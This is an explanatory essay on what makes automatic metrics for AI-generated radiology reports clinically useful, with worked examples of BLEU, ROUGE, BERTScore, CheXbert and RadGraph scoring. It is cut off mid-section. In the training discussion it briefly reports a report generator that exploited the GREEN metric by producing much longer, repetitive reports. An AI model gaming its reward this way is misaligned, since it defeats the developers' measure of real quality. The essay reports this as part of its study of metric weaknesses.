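# What makes an evaluation metric clinically useful for automatically generated radiology reports

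## Generated radiology reports and the metrics that score them

Radiology report generation uses AI to write a radiology report directly from medical images, such as chest X-rays or CT scans (computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray slices). An evaluation metric gives a generated report a numerical score for quality, usually by comparing it with a report that a radiologist wrote for the same images. Researchers have proposed many metrics, and these often rank the same reports differently. A common view is that a clinically useful metric has to score clinical meaning regardless of wording, show which findings produced the score, and run on large numbers of reports. Assessing this view requires knowing what a radiology report is, what counts as an error in one, and how to tell whether a metric is good.

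### The report and the systems that draft it

Radiologists usually write their reports for the doctor who ordered the scan and will decide on treatment. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, treats the final report as the definitive record of the examination. It also says the report should answer any specific question the referring doctor asked.

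The Findings and Impression sections of the report matter most for evaluation. The Findings section describes what is visible in anatomical and pathological terms, such as the location of fluid or the size of a mass. The Impression gives the conclusion. Under the College's guidance, it should contain a specific diagnosis when possible, a list of candidate diagnoses when appropriate, and any follow-up tests the radiologist suggests. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the ideal report as clear and concise, with either an opinion or an explanation of why the images do not allow one. The two sections can look very different for the same patient because Findings are mostly description and Impressions are mostly judgement, so a metric's good results on Findings are weak evidence of how it will do on Impressions.

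Most current generators use a vision encoder to turn the image into numerical features, from which a language model writes the text. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) identifies invented findings and omissions as the main weaknesses of this approach. Companies are nonetheless moving it toward hospital use. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had granted Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval, to First Read, a tool that drafts report text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). A later study by First Read's maker, Aidoc, included more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation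 Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, compared 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a baseline called the normal template, a fixed report that lists only normal findings for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their reports, the best model made 2.08 serious errors per report, against 2.53 for the template, and three of the ten models beat the template. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset did statistically worse than the template. By this count, a radiologist correcting one of those CT drafts would have more serious errors to fix than one who started from the template. The counts come from RadMatch, itself an automatic metric, so these comparisons depend on its accuracy.

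### Two drafts for one patient

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and writes this (the case is invented):

> Moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly. Degenerative changes of the spine.

Two AI systems draft reports from the same image. Candidate A:

> Left-sided pleural fluid, moderate. Heart mildly enlarged. No pneumothorax.

Candidate B:

> Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly. Degenerative changes of the spine.

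The radiologist's text is the *reference report*, the one a metric scores against. Each draft is a *candidate report*.

A pleural effusion is fluid in the thin space between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can make the lung collapse. The American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may need immediate or urgent intervention. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Degenerative changes of the spine are wear and tear, common in older people and rarely related to the reason for a chest X-ray.

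A *finding* is one clinical observation, which Corbière and colleagues define as the smallest piece of a report that could have a clinical consequence by itself. By that definition, the reference has four findings, including "no pneumothorax". Normal findings matter too. If a doctor orders a CT scan because of a suspected blood clot in the lungs and there is none, a draft that omits "no pulmonary embolism" leaves out what the doctor most wanted to know.

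An *attribute* is a detail of a finding, such as its side, location, size, severity, certainty or change over time. "Moderate" and "left" are attributes of the effusion. RadMatch grades ten attributes, including measurements and the diagnosis attached to a finding.

A *clinically significant error* is a difference from the reference that could change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Candidate A rewords nearly everything, but its only error is omitting the spine. Candidate B's only error is far more dangerous, even though B keeps twelve of the reference's thirteen words.

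Doctors sometimes drain a moderate effusion by passing a needle through the chest wall into the fluid. A doctor who trusted candidate B would aim at the right side, where there is no fluid and the needle could puncture the lung, causing the pneumothorax that the report rules out. In practice the doctor would probably examine the patient or use ultrasound first and catch the mistake, but a report should be safe to use without the reader having to repeat the work. A radiologist who compared next week's X-ray with candidate B would also wrongly conclude that a right effusion had cleared up and a new one had appeared on the left, when nothing had changed.

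Candidate A's omission would hardly ever matter, but it could, because a finding's significance depends on why the doctor ordered the image. If a patient has unexplained back pain, for example, the spine might be important.

The reference report is one radiologist's account of the image, but these metrics all treat it as correct. A candidate report can differ from the reference because the candidate is right and the reference is wrong.

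### Six kinds of error

A shared list of error types lets several radiologists mark the same report in a comparable way. The list that much of this field uses comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, for which six radiologists marked 200 pairs of reference and candidate reports. It has six categories, illustrated here with variations on the invented case:

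1. False finding. The candidate adds a pneumonia that the reference does not mention.
2. Omission of a finding. The effusion is missing.
3. Wrong location. The effusion is on the right, as in candidate B.
4. Wrong severity. The effusion is "small" where the reference has "moderate".
5. Invented comparison. The candidate has the effusion growing "since the previous X-ray", and the reference mentions no previous X-ray. Real reports are full of such comparisons, so a model trained on them can produce one even when it has only a single image to work from.
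6. Omitted comparison. The reference notes that the effusion has grown since yesterday, and the candidate reports an effusion with no mention of the change.

In each category, the radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. Candidate A would probably get one insignificant omission, and candidate B one significant wrong location. Each would then have one error in total, so only the split by significance would distinguish them.

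Other researchers have used all or part of the list. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to build a larger set of marked reports in *RadEval*. In *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation*, two radiologists used the first four categories to judge a new generator.

The list leaves some decisions to whoever does the counting. One radiologist might record candidate B's mistake as one wrong location, and another as two errors, a false effusion on the right and an omitted one on the left. RadMatch treats the same abnormality on the wrong side as one error. Other mistakes have no obvious category, such as confusing "possible pneumonia" with "pneumonia", which differ in certainty rather than location or severity. That gap is not trivial, at least for CT. When Corbière and colleagues had radiologists mark errors in 300 chest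 and abdomen CT reports, hallucinated findings and errors of certainty made up most of the 1,582 errors logged.

### What people use metrics for

The most familiar use of these metrics is to compare models. A research group runs several models on the same test images, averages each model's scores, and publishes a ranking. A metric can score many individual reports wrongly and still rank the models correctly, provided its errors do not systematically favour one model.

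Developers also use metrics to find out what is wrong with a particular model, and an average score is not much help with that. Corbière and colleagues found that a CT model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the studies in one dataset, and in 86% of patients whose reference report described a prostate. A developer can tell from these figures that the statement is not coming from the image, which would not be clear from a mediocre overall score alone.

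A third use of metrics is in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that score well, so if a metric supplies the score, the model will come to favor outputs that exploit any weakness in the metric. Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, describe a system whose clinical accuracy improved when its developers trained it partly on a text-similarity metric. But Corbière and colleagues point to a project that used GREEN, a metric built on a language model, to score reports during training. The scores rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, and most of the extra length was repetition.

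Finally, a hospital that has installed a generator may want to know whether it still works, for instance after buying a new scanner. The draft exists before any reference does, so one option is to wait until the radiologist has corrected and signed the report, then use the signed version as the reference. This is convenient, but a radiologist who has just read the draft may leave its mistakes in, and the comparison will then miss them.

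Radiologists could in principle do all of this themselves, and their judgement is the standard that metrics try to reproduce, but there are too many reports to read. Xu and colleagues report that the official MIMIC-CXR test set has 2,347 studies with a Findings section, and that the test set of a newer collection, ReXGradient-160K, has 10,000. Comparing ten models on the MIMIC-CXR set alone means reading 23,470 candidate reports against their references. Assuming two minutes per report, which may be optimistic, that is about 780 hours, or twenty weeks of full-time work for one radiologist. The work has to be repeated whenever a model changes. Training needs scores continuously, which rules out human readers almost entirely.

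Radiologists are also short of time. Mamdouh and colleagues note that demand for imaging has been outgrowing the workforce. That shortage is a large part of why people want generated reports. Mehmood and colleagues report that a typical academic department produces thousands of studies a week.

Human evaluations tend to be small or absent. In *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation*, two radiologists read 50 cases with three candidate reports each. Mehmood and colleagues audited 13 studies of medical image-and-language models and found that four included any evaluation by human experts, though not all 13 were about report generation, so the figure is only a rough guide. *RadCLARE*, a study of automated error detection in about 1.44 million finalised hospital reports, similarly relied on radiologists' annotations of 1,000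 of them. Researchers usually have people mark a small sample, then use it to decide whether to trust an automatic method on the rest.

### Kendall's τ with four reports

That decision usually depends on Kendall's τ (tau), a statistic that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It ranges from -1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

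Take four candidate reports. A radiologist counts the errors in each, and a metric scores each, with higher meaning better.

| Report | Radiologist's error count | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.90 |
| Q | 1 | 0.60 |
| R | 3 | 0.70 |
| S | 5 | 0.20 |

From best to worst, the radiologist's order is P, Q, R, S and the metric's is P, R, Q, S. Four reports make six pairs: PQ, PR, PS, QR, QS and RS. For each pair, check whether the radiologist and the metric prefer the same report. They do in five cases. The exception is QR, where the radiologist prefers Q and the metric score is higher for R. Pairs in the same order are *concordant* and pairs in opposite orders are *discordant*, and τ is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs:

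$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

If the metric had instead given S, the worst report, a score of 0.95, all three pairs that contain S would flip. That would leave two concordant pairs and four discordant ones, and τ would fall to -0.33. One such error has a large effect among four reports but would barely change τ among hundreds, so a metric with a respectable τ may still have given a dangerous report a high score.

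Error counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common, and most studies use τ_b, a version that adjusts for them. If the radiologist had found one error in R as well as in Q, the pair QR would be neither concordant nor discordant. The numerator would be 5, and the denominator would be the square root of 5 × 6, because five pairs would be untied in the radiologist's counts and six in the metric's scores. The result would be 0.91. It would be below 1, even though no pair is ranked in opposite orders, because the metric gives different scores to two reports with the same error count.

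When there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are reversed. A good metric gives higher scores to reports with fewer errors, so its raw correlation with the error count is negative. Xu and colleagues report the negative value, while Corbière and colleagues flip the sign so that higher is better.

The result also depends on which errors the radiologists counted. If they counted all errors, candidates A and B tie at one each, so the pair adds nothing to the numerator of τ_b however a metric orders it. If they counted only significant errors, A has none and B has one, so a metric that ranks B above A orders the pair incorrectly.

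## The argument for the three criteria

A metric takes the place of a radiologist who would otherwise compare the generated report with the reference report, so its score should depend on clinical meaning, as the radiologist's judgment would. People act on the score, so they need to see what produced it. They also need to score thousands of reports, and again whenever the model changes, so scoring each report must take few resources.

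Dua, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation*, put this most directly. They ask what a metric must do to be clinically useful, and answer that three properties are necessary:

- *Semantic understanding*: the metric assesses whether two reports convey the same clinical information, however each one phrases it.
- *Interpretability*: the score has a clear and direct connection to clinical content, so that clinicians and developers can examine where the reports agree and diverge.
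- *Scalability*: the metric evaluates large volumes of reports efficiently, and keeps the other two properties while doing so.

Dua and colleagues' own metric, ICARE, uses a language model to write multiple-choice questions from each report. The model answers every question twice, once from the reference report and once from the candidate, and the score is the share of questions whose two answers match. Dua and colleagues say that ICARE has all three properties, and that most earlier metrics are scalable but fall short on meaning, interpretability or both.

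### Published versions of the argument

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) made parts of this argument earlier, in *GREEN*. They wanted metrics to assess factual correctness and levels of uncertainty, and to be "interpretable in a scalable fashion" so that experts could feed what they learned back into the model. They also wanted metrics to be open-source, because sending patient reports to a commercial language model usually requires removing identifying details and getting approval from an ethics board.

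A metric needs to be "interpretable in a scalable fashion" because explanations take time to read. GREEN generates one for every error, but hardly anyone will read them all for a test set of 2,347 reports. It therefore also groups similar explanations and prints the most typical ones for each type of error. In the paper's sample summary, the entry for false findings is "Small right pleural effusion", so a developer can quickly see which false finding the model keeps reporting.

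Later papers fault earlier metrics on much the same grounds. *ReFINE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises word-overlap metrics and metrics with fixed lists of findings for failing to capture meaning, and MRScore, a trained metric, for giving a single total with no breakdown. It criticises RadCliQ, which combines several older metrics to predict radiologists' error counts, for depending on scarce and expensive human annotations. It also objects to online language models because of privacy and cost. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) concentrates on the lack of detail and interpretability, and *GEMA-Score* makes a similar complaint about metrics built on language models.

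Liu and colleagues count the cost of building a metric as part of its scalability, while Dua and colleagues mostly use the term to mean that the metric runs without human review. A useful definition has to cover time, cost and privacy risk across many reports, repeated runs, different hospitals and different body parts.

Interpretability is even less settled. Ostmeier and colleagues presented explanations of errors as one of GREEN's main advantages, but Dua and colleagues call GREEN opaque, along with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words. *RadReason* (2025) criticizes GREEN for having no sub-scores, and Corbière and colleagues object that its explanations are free text that isn't tied to particular sentences. Each of these papers introduces a new metric and sets a standard for interpretability close to what that metric can meet. It seems better to treat interpretability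 as the degree to which a person can see which findings produced a score and check them, and then to ask how much each use requires.

### Does a metric have to respond to meaning?

BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, can give a single report the same score whether it agrees with the reference or contradicts it. Ostmeier and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "pleural effusion present" and two candidates, "pleural effusion is present" and "pleural effusion not present". BLEU gives both candidates 0.75, because each contains the reference's three words plus one more.

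The case is less obvious for comparing models, because only average scores matter. If more accurate models also tend to use more of the radiologist's words, an overlap metric could rank them correctly without measuring meaning. But models also differ in style. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rephrase reports from seven CT report generators, with changes meant to preserve the clinical content, then scored them again. Scores on four text-similarity metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. Nobody independently checked that the rephrasing preserved the meaning, so some of the drop may reflect changes in content. Still, shifts anywhere near that size could easily put a model that imitates the local style ahead of a more accurate one.

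### Does anyone need to see what produced the score?

Comparing two models does not seem to require an explanation. Corbière and colleagues tested this by having the judge model in RadMatch read both reports and return the number of significant errors in a single call, instead of extracting findings, matching them and grading the differences. The table shows how well each version agreed with radiologists, measured by Kendall's τ.

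| Reports and radiologists' count | Full RadMatch | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Chest and abdomen CT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Chest and abdomen CT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Someone who only wanted a ranking could use the bare number and lose almost nothing.

Doctors also act on laboratory results without seeing how the analyser produced them, because the laboratory has validated the analyser. Validation might justify trusting a metric too, but the analogy is imperfect because blood samples change little from year to year, while each new model writes and makes mistakes in its own way. GREEN agreed with radiologists better than earlier metrics did, but it still rewarded repetition when developers used it to train a model. Developers who can inspect the errors behind a score have a decent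 chance of noticing such problems early.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, make the stronger claim that a single number cannot distinguish significant errors from harmless ones because both may incur the same penalty. This is true of metrics that penalise every difference equally, but a metric can penalise dangerous errors more. CRIMSON does this, and it correctly sorted 78% of the paper's test pairs into significant and harmless. However, a single number cannot give the reason for the penalty. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts reports, notes that even a score that agrees well with experts does not indicate why a report is inadequate.

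The reason for a score matters most to people who have to fix errors. A radiologist who learns only that candidate B scored 0.6 has to reread the whole draft, but if she also learns that the side of the effusion is in doubt, she can look at the image and correct one word.

### Does every use involve thousands of reports?

The best argument for volume is that good models are often close together. In Corbière and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-CXR, the best model made 2.08 significant errors per report and the third best made 2.28. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that errors occur at random, so that the variance of the count equals its mean. With 100 reports from each model, the standard error of the difference would be

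$$\sqrt{\frac{2.08 + 2.28}{100}} \approx 0.21$$

which is as large as the gap itself. With all 2,347 reports in the official test set, it would be about 0.04, and the gap would be clear. Scoring both models on the same images usually helps, but a hundred reports would still be a thin basis for choosing between them.

When a metric checks a single draft before a radiologist signs it, the radiologist's waiting time matters most. RadMatch takes about 50 seconds per body CT report on two consumer graphics cards when it handles one report at a time. That would be awkward for training but tolerable for a check that runs while the radiologist reads another case. Even a hospital with 5,000 CT studies a week could check them all on one machine in about 69 hours. Privacy is probably a harder constraint than speed in this setting.

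An automated metric can also require a lot of computation. Dua and colleagues argue that ICARE is scalable because every step runs without a person. In their experiments, though, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote about 40 questions per report, and they discarded more than two thirds of these because the model could answer them without the report or could not answer them with it.

### Which uses need which criteria

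Finding a model's faults requires interpretability almost by definition, but it often doesn't require many reports. Twenty reports would have been enough to expose the fault in the CT model that reported a hysterectomy in 84% of studies. Finding a fault that appears once in 500 reports requires many more.

A metric used for training must, above all, be able to score a large number of reports. The training algorithm uses only the score, so explanations are for the people supervising the training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *ReEvalMed* that a metric that misses what clinicians value may reward unsafe reports. A text-similarity metric can still be useful as one part of the reward, as in the system that Mamdouh and colleagues describe, but relying on it alone would encourage the model to copy common phrases.

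When a hospital monitors an installed generator, the reference may be a draft that a radiologist has corrected and signed. Most of the reference's wording then comes from the draft, so paraphrase is much less of a problem than usual. Even a word-overlap metric would give a rough idea of how much the radiologist changed, but it would count changing "right" to "left" as only a one-word edit. Monitoring also requires the judge model to stay the same. Corbière and colleagues chose an open model partly because they can keep its version fixed. If a company updates an online judge, a hospital may not be able to tell whether the drafts got worse or the scoring changed.

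Dua and colleagues suggest that ICARE could monitor a generator without reference reports, by tracking whether its drafts contain answers to a fixed set of clinical questions. This would catch a generator that stopped mentioning pneumothorax but would miss the error in candidate B, because a report that puts the effusion on the wrong side still answers the question of which side it is on.

| Use | Semantic understanding | Interpretability | Scalability |
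|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Necessary | Helpful for checking the ranking | Necessary when models are close |
| Finding a model's faults | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful, mainly for rare faults |
| Training | Necessary for at least part of the reward | Helpful for noticing exploits | Necessary |
| Monitoring an installed generator | Necessary | Helpful for raising an alarm, necessary for acting on it | Necessary, including low privacy risk |
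| Checking one draft before signing | Necessary | Necessary | Speed and privacy matter, volume does not |

Of the three criteria, only semantic understanding is necessary for every purpose. The claim that a clinically useful metric needs all three is therefore too strong, unless one metric has to serve every purpose. A research group could reasonably train with a fast metric that returns only a number, then use a slower, more detailed one to look for faults. Lu and colleagues similarly recommend a trained single-pass judge model where efficiency matters, and a less efficient two-pass method where it is critical to balance catching real errors against tolerating harmless differences.

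### Necessary but not sufficient

At most, the argument shows that a metric without these properties would be inadequate for some purpose. It does not show that a metric with all three would be good enough, and the two invented drafts suggest it might not be.

ICARE calculates one agreement rate for questions written from the reference and another for questions written from the candidate, then averages them. Every question counts equally. Suppose ICARE keeps two questions for each finding, and one of the effusion questions asks which side the effusion is on.

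Candidate A leaves out the spine, so it gets six of the eight reference questions right, assuming no lucky guesses. Everything it includes is correct, so it gets six out of six on its own questions. Candidate B puts the effusion on the wrong side, so it gets one question wrong in each set of eight.

$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{8} + \frac{6}{6}\right) = 0.875 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\right) = 0.875$$

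The scores are identical, although draft B is much more dangerous. The metric compared the clinical content correctly and automatically, and anyone can see which questions produced the score, but it didn't account for how much each difference matters. The exact tie depends on the number of questions, but ICARE weights all questions equally by definition.

### Other lists of criteria

Li and colleagues worked with clinicians to list what a report has to get right, such as location, severity, size and change over time, then named three capabilities a metric should have. *Discrimination* means giving substantially lower scores to reports with clinically dangerous errors. *Robustness* means not penalising clinically harmless differences. *Monotonicity* means that the score keeps falling as errors become more serious.

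When two reports differ only in wording, a metric needs only semantic understanding to be robust. But one of Li and colleagues' examples of a harmless change moves the reported position of a breathing tube from within 1 cm of the point where the windpipe divides to within 0.9 cm. The two reports assert different things, so a metric must reflect some knowledge of patient care to treat the difference as harmless. Discrimination requires the same knowledge, as candidate B shows, so semantic understanding is necessary for both criteria but not sufficient for either.

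Monotonicity depends mostly on how a metric combines errors into a score. A metric could identify and explain every error and still combine them badly. GREEN's score, for example, is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. A missed pneumothorax and an understated effusion therefore lower the score by the same amount if both count as significant. If no findings match, the score is zero whether the report has one significant error or ten.

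Li and colleagues also call interpretability essential for clinical users, but they do not test it. Their criteria do not include running cost and overlap with Dua and colleagues' criteria mainly on clinical meaning.

Sharma and colleagues want a metric to be insensitive to writing style, sensitive to subtle but critical factual mismatches, and able to recognise synonyms. These all fall under semantic understanding, although deciding which mismatches are critical again takes clinical judgement. They also measure agreement with expert ratings, which is better thought of as evidence that a metric works than as a separate property. Insensitivity to style is not enough by itself, because a metric that gave every report the same score would have it too. In their results, CRG, a metric based on whether certain abnormalities are present or absent, was among the least affected by rephrasing but correlated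 negatively with the experts' ratings.

In *ReportQA*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask for clinical relevance and flexibility. They start from a different reader, the clinician who must make decisions using only the report, not the image. On this view, a good report lets the clinician correctly answer questions about the patient. Clinical relevance in this sense is close to semantic understanding. Flexibility means that new findings and attributes can be added without a large new annotation effort. It belongs under scalability if that includes moving between body parts, but not if scalability means volume alone, since a metric could process a million chest X-ray reports overnight and still be unable to represent a liver lesion. Flexibility is also a matter of degree, since Shi and colleagues' own method needs radiologists to help define the findings and attributes for each dataset.

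Corbière and colleagues' main criterion is auditability, a strict form of interpretability. A language model can produce a score and a plausible explanation that the score doesn't depend on. RadMatch calculates its error count from a stored record of findings and verdicts, so if a radiologist corrects an entry, anyone can recalculate the count. *RadSEM* (2026) extends the idea to the scoring rule, arguing that clinicians should also be able to review how much weight it gives abnormal findings, how it treats omissions and when it gives partial credit. This is reasonable because people can disagree about the weights even when they agree about every error.

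*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* outlines a six-part framework that is still in development. One part, coherence, covers whether a report is clear, internally consistent and well communicated. None of the three criteria fully covers coherence. For example, a draft can contain every correct finding but leave the urgent one until the last line.

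## What shared words, labels and entity graphs miss

Before language models could compare two reports directly, researchers counted shared words, or used a trained model to extract diagnoses and clinical terms from each report and compared those. Later metrics of this kind fixed faults in earlier ones, and most are still in use. But none of those that a person can calculate by hand ranks candidate A, which only omits the wear and tear in the spine, above candidate B, which puts the effusion on the wrong side.

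### Counting shared words

Report generation took its oldest metrics from other fields: BLEU (2002) from machine translation and ROUGE (2004) from summarisation. BLEU uses *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n*, it calculates a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a phrase. A candidate could still score well by containing only a few safe words, so BLEU lowers the score when the candidate is shorter than the reference. If the candidate has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

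$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)\times\left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

$N$ is often 4, but *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report generators, uses 2.

The invented reference has 13 words. Candidate A has nine, counting "left-sided" as one. Four of them ("pleural", "moderate", "no" and "pneumothorax") are in the reference, so $p_1$ is 4/9. Only one of A's eight word pairs, "no pneumothorax", is in the reference, so $p_2$ is 1/8. The length penalty is 0.64, so A's BLEU-2 is 0.15. Candidate B shares 12 of its 13 words and 10 of its 12 pairs with the reference and has no length penalty, so it scores 0.88. With BLEU-4, B scores 0.84 and A scores zero, because A has no run of three words in common with the reference. In practice, BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so one report like A would not make the overall score zero.

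ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the candidate gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. Their harmonic mean, F1, simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{c + r}$$

For A, the longest common subsequence has three words, for example "pleural no pneumothorax". "Moderate" doesn't lengthen it because the word comes after "pleural" in A but before it in the reference. A scores 6/22, or about 0.27, and B scores 24/26, or 0.92.

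These scores penalise A mainly for its vocabulary. If A had copied the radiologist's wording but still left out the last sentence, it would have scored 16/21, or 0.76, on ROUGE-L with the same clinical content. B would still score higher, because naming the wrong side changes only one word, while A's omission removes five.

Negation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Ostmeier and colleagues compare the candidates "pleural effusion is present" and "pleural effusion not present" with the reference "pleural effusion present". BLEU gives both candidates the same score, even when it also counts word pairs (BLEU-2 is 0.50 for both). ROUGE-L gives both 6/7, or 0.86, because three words match in order. Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.57 for both, which is the score if only two words match. This is probably because their candidates end in a full stop and their reference doesn't, so the software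 may have treated "present." and "present" as different words.

The two candidates are identical except that one has "is" where the other has "not", and the reference contains neither word. Any metric that only checks for exact matches will therefore give them the same score, whatever $N$ or tokenisation it uses.

### Comparing words by similarity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In their example, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares *embeddings* instead of looking for exact matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model such as BERT produces for a word in its context, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore measures how close two embeddings are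 by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

BERTScore pairs each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Recall works the other way round. If the candidate's $c$ words have embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_c$ and the reference's $r$ words have embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_r$, then

$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i}\, \cos(u_j, v_i) \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\, \cos(u_j, v_i)$$

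The final score is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. "Fluid" can now get most of the credit for matching "effusion", and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that "no pneumothorax seen" could score well against "no evidence of collapsed lung". They also warn that BERTScore may give high scores to statements that are plausible but wrong.

The formula shows why. "Left" and "right" occur in almost identical contexts, so their embeddings are probably close, and the change of side in B would lower the score only slightly. A single wrong word also lowers the score less as the report gets longer. Suppose a wrong word has a similarity of 0.5 to its best match and every other word matches perfectly. Precision then falls by 0.125 in a four-word sentence and by 0.005 in a 100-word report. (The real drop would be a bit larger, since changing a word also shifts the embeddings of its neighbours.)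 Even on the very short negation pair, Ostmeier and colleagues report BERTScores of 0.85 for the correct statement and 0.75 for its opposite.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. The weight of a word is $-\log$ of the share of reference texts that contain it. This is sensible for general text but could be harmful in radiology, where "no" reverses a finding and is very common. If 95% of reports contain "no", its weight is 0.05, about a ninetieth of the 4.6 given to a word found in 1% of them.

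### Fourteen labels

Another approach compares the abnormalities each report mentions, regardless of wording. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) describes its early use for automatic summaries of radiology reports, after researchers found factual errors in nearly 30% of such summaries. The metric needs a *labeller*, a program that reads a report and fills in a fixed checklist.

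The usual labeller is CheXbert, a BERT model that Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained first on the output of an older, rule-based labeller, CheXpert, and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. Its checklist has 14 entries. Twelve are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the central chest), cardiomegaly, lung lesion, lung opacity, oedema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormality and fracture. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". Each entry except "no finding" can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank.

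CheXbert F1 compares the labels of the two reports across a test set. For each label, a true positive (TP) is a case where both reports have it, a false positive (FP) is one where only the candidate does, and a false negative (FN) is one where only the reference does:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Researchers either average the labels' F1 scores (macro F1), which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, or add up the counts across all labels and calculate a single F1 score (micro F1).

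Comparing labels deals with both problems in the word-overlap metrics, at least for findings on the labeller's list. "Pleural effusion not present" gets a negative label, so it scores zero against a positive reference. "Heart mildly enlarged" and "mild cardiomegaly" should get the same label. A trained labeller also handles wording that rules miss. For "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", the rule-based CheXpert labeller marked fracture as positive, while a model that Smit and colleagues trained only on CheXpert's output correctly marked it as negative.

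The invented reference, candidate A and candidate B all get the same labels: effusion positive, cardiomegaly positive, pneumothorax negative. Both candidates therefore score 1.0. The checklist doesn't record side, size or location, so B's error doesn't affect its score. Neither does A's omission, because degenerative changes are not on the list. That omission is harmless here, but the list also leaves out air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel. And when researchers count only whether a finding is present, a report that says "no pneumothorax" scores the same as one that never mentions it.

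The labeller also makes mistakes. On 687 hand-labelled reports from MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert had an average F1 of 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805, but its score was 0.940 for atelectasis and only 0.534 for "other pleural abnormality". It may do worse on other datasets. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a study whose researchers built a second labeller because CheXbert's performance varied on their dataset.

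### Entities and relations

To keep details such as side and severity, a metric has to extract more than a checklist. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, designed a scheme that turns a report into a graph. Its nodes are *entities*, words or short phrases that name either a body part (anatomy) or something the radiologist observed. An observation can be definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three kinds of *relation* connect the entities:

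- *Modify* links a describing word to what it describes.
- *Located at* links an observation to a body part.
- *Suggestive of* links one observation to another that it points to, such as an opacity to an infection.

Radiologists marked up 500 chest X-ray reports in this way, and Jain and colleagues trained a model to do it automatically.

The first sentence of the invented reference has four entities. "Moderate" and "effusion" are observations, and "left" and "pleural" are anatomy. "Moderate" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and a *located at* relation runs from "effusion" to "pleural". The whole report has ten entities and six relations.

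RadGraph F1 measures how much two such graphs overlap. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, defined three versions, now often called simple, partial and complete. The simple version lists each entity with its type. The partial version adds whether a relation starts from the entity, and the complete version adds the type of that relation and the entity it leads to. If $V$ is the list from the reference and $\hat{V}$ the list from the candidate, the score is

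$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|V \cap \hat{V}|}{|V| + |\hat{V}|}$$

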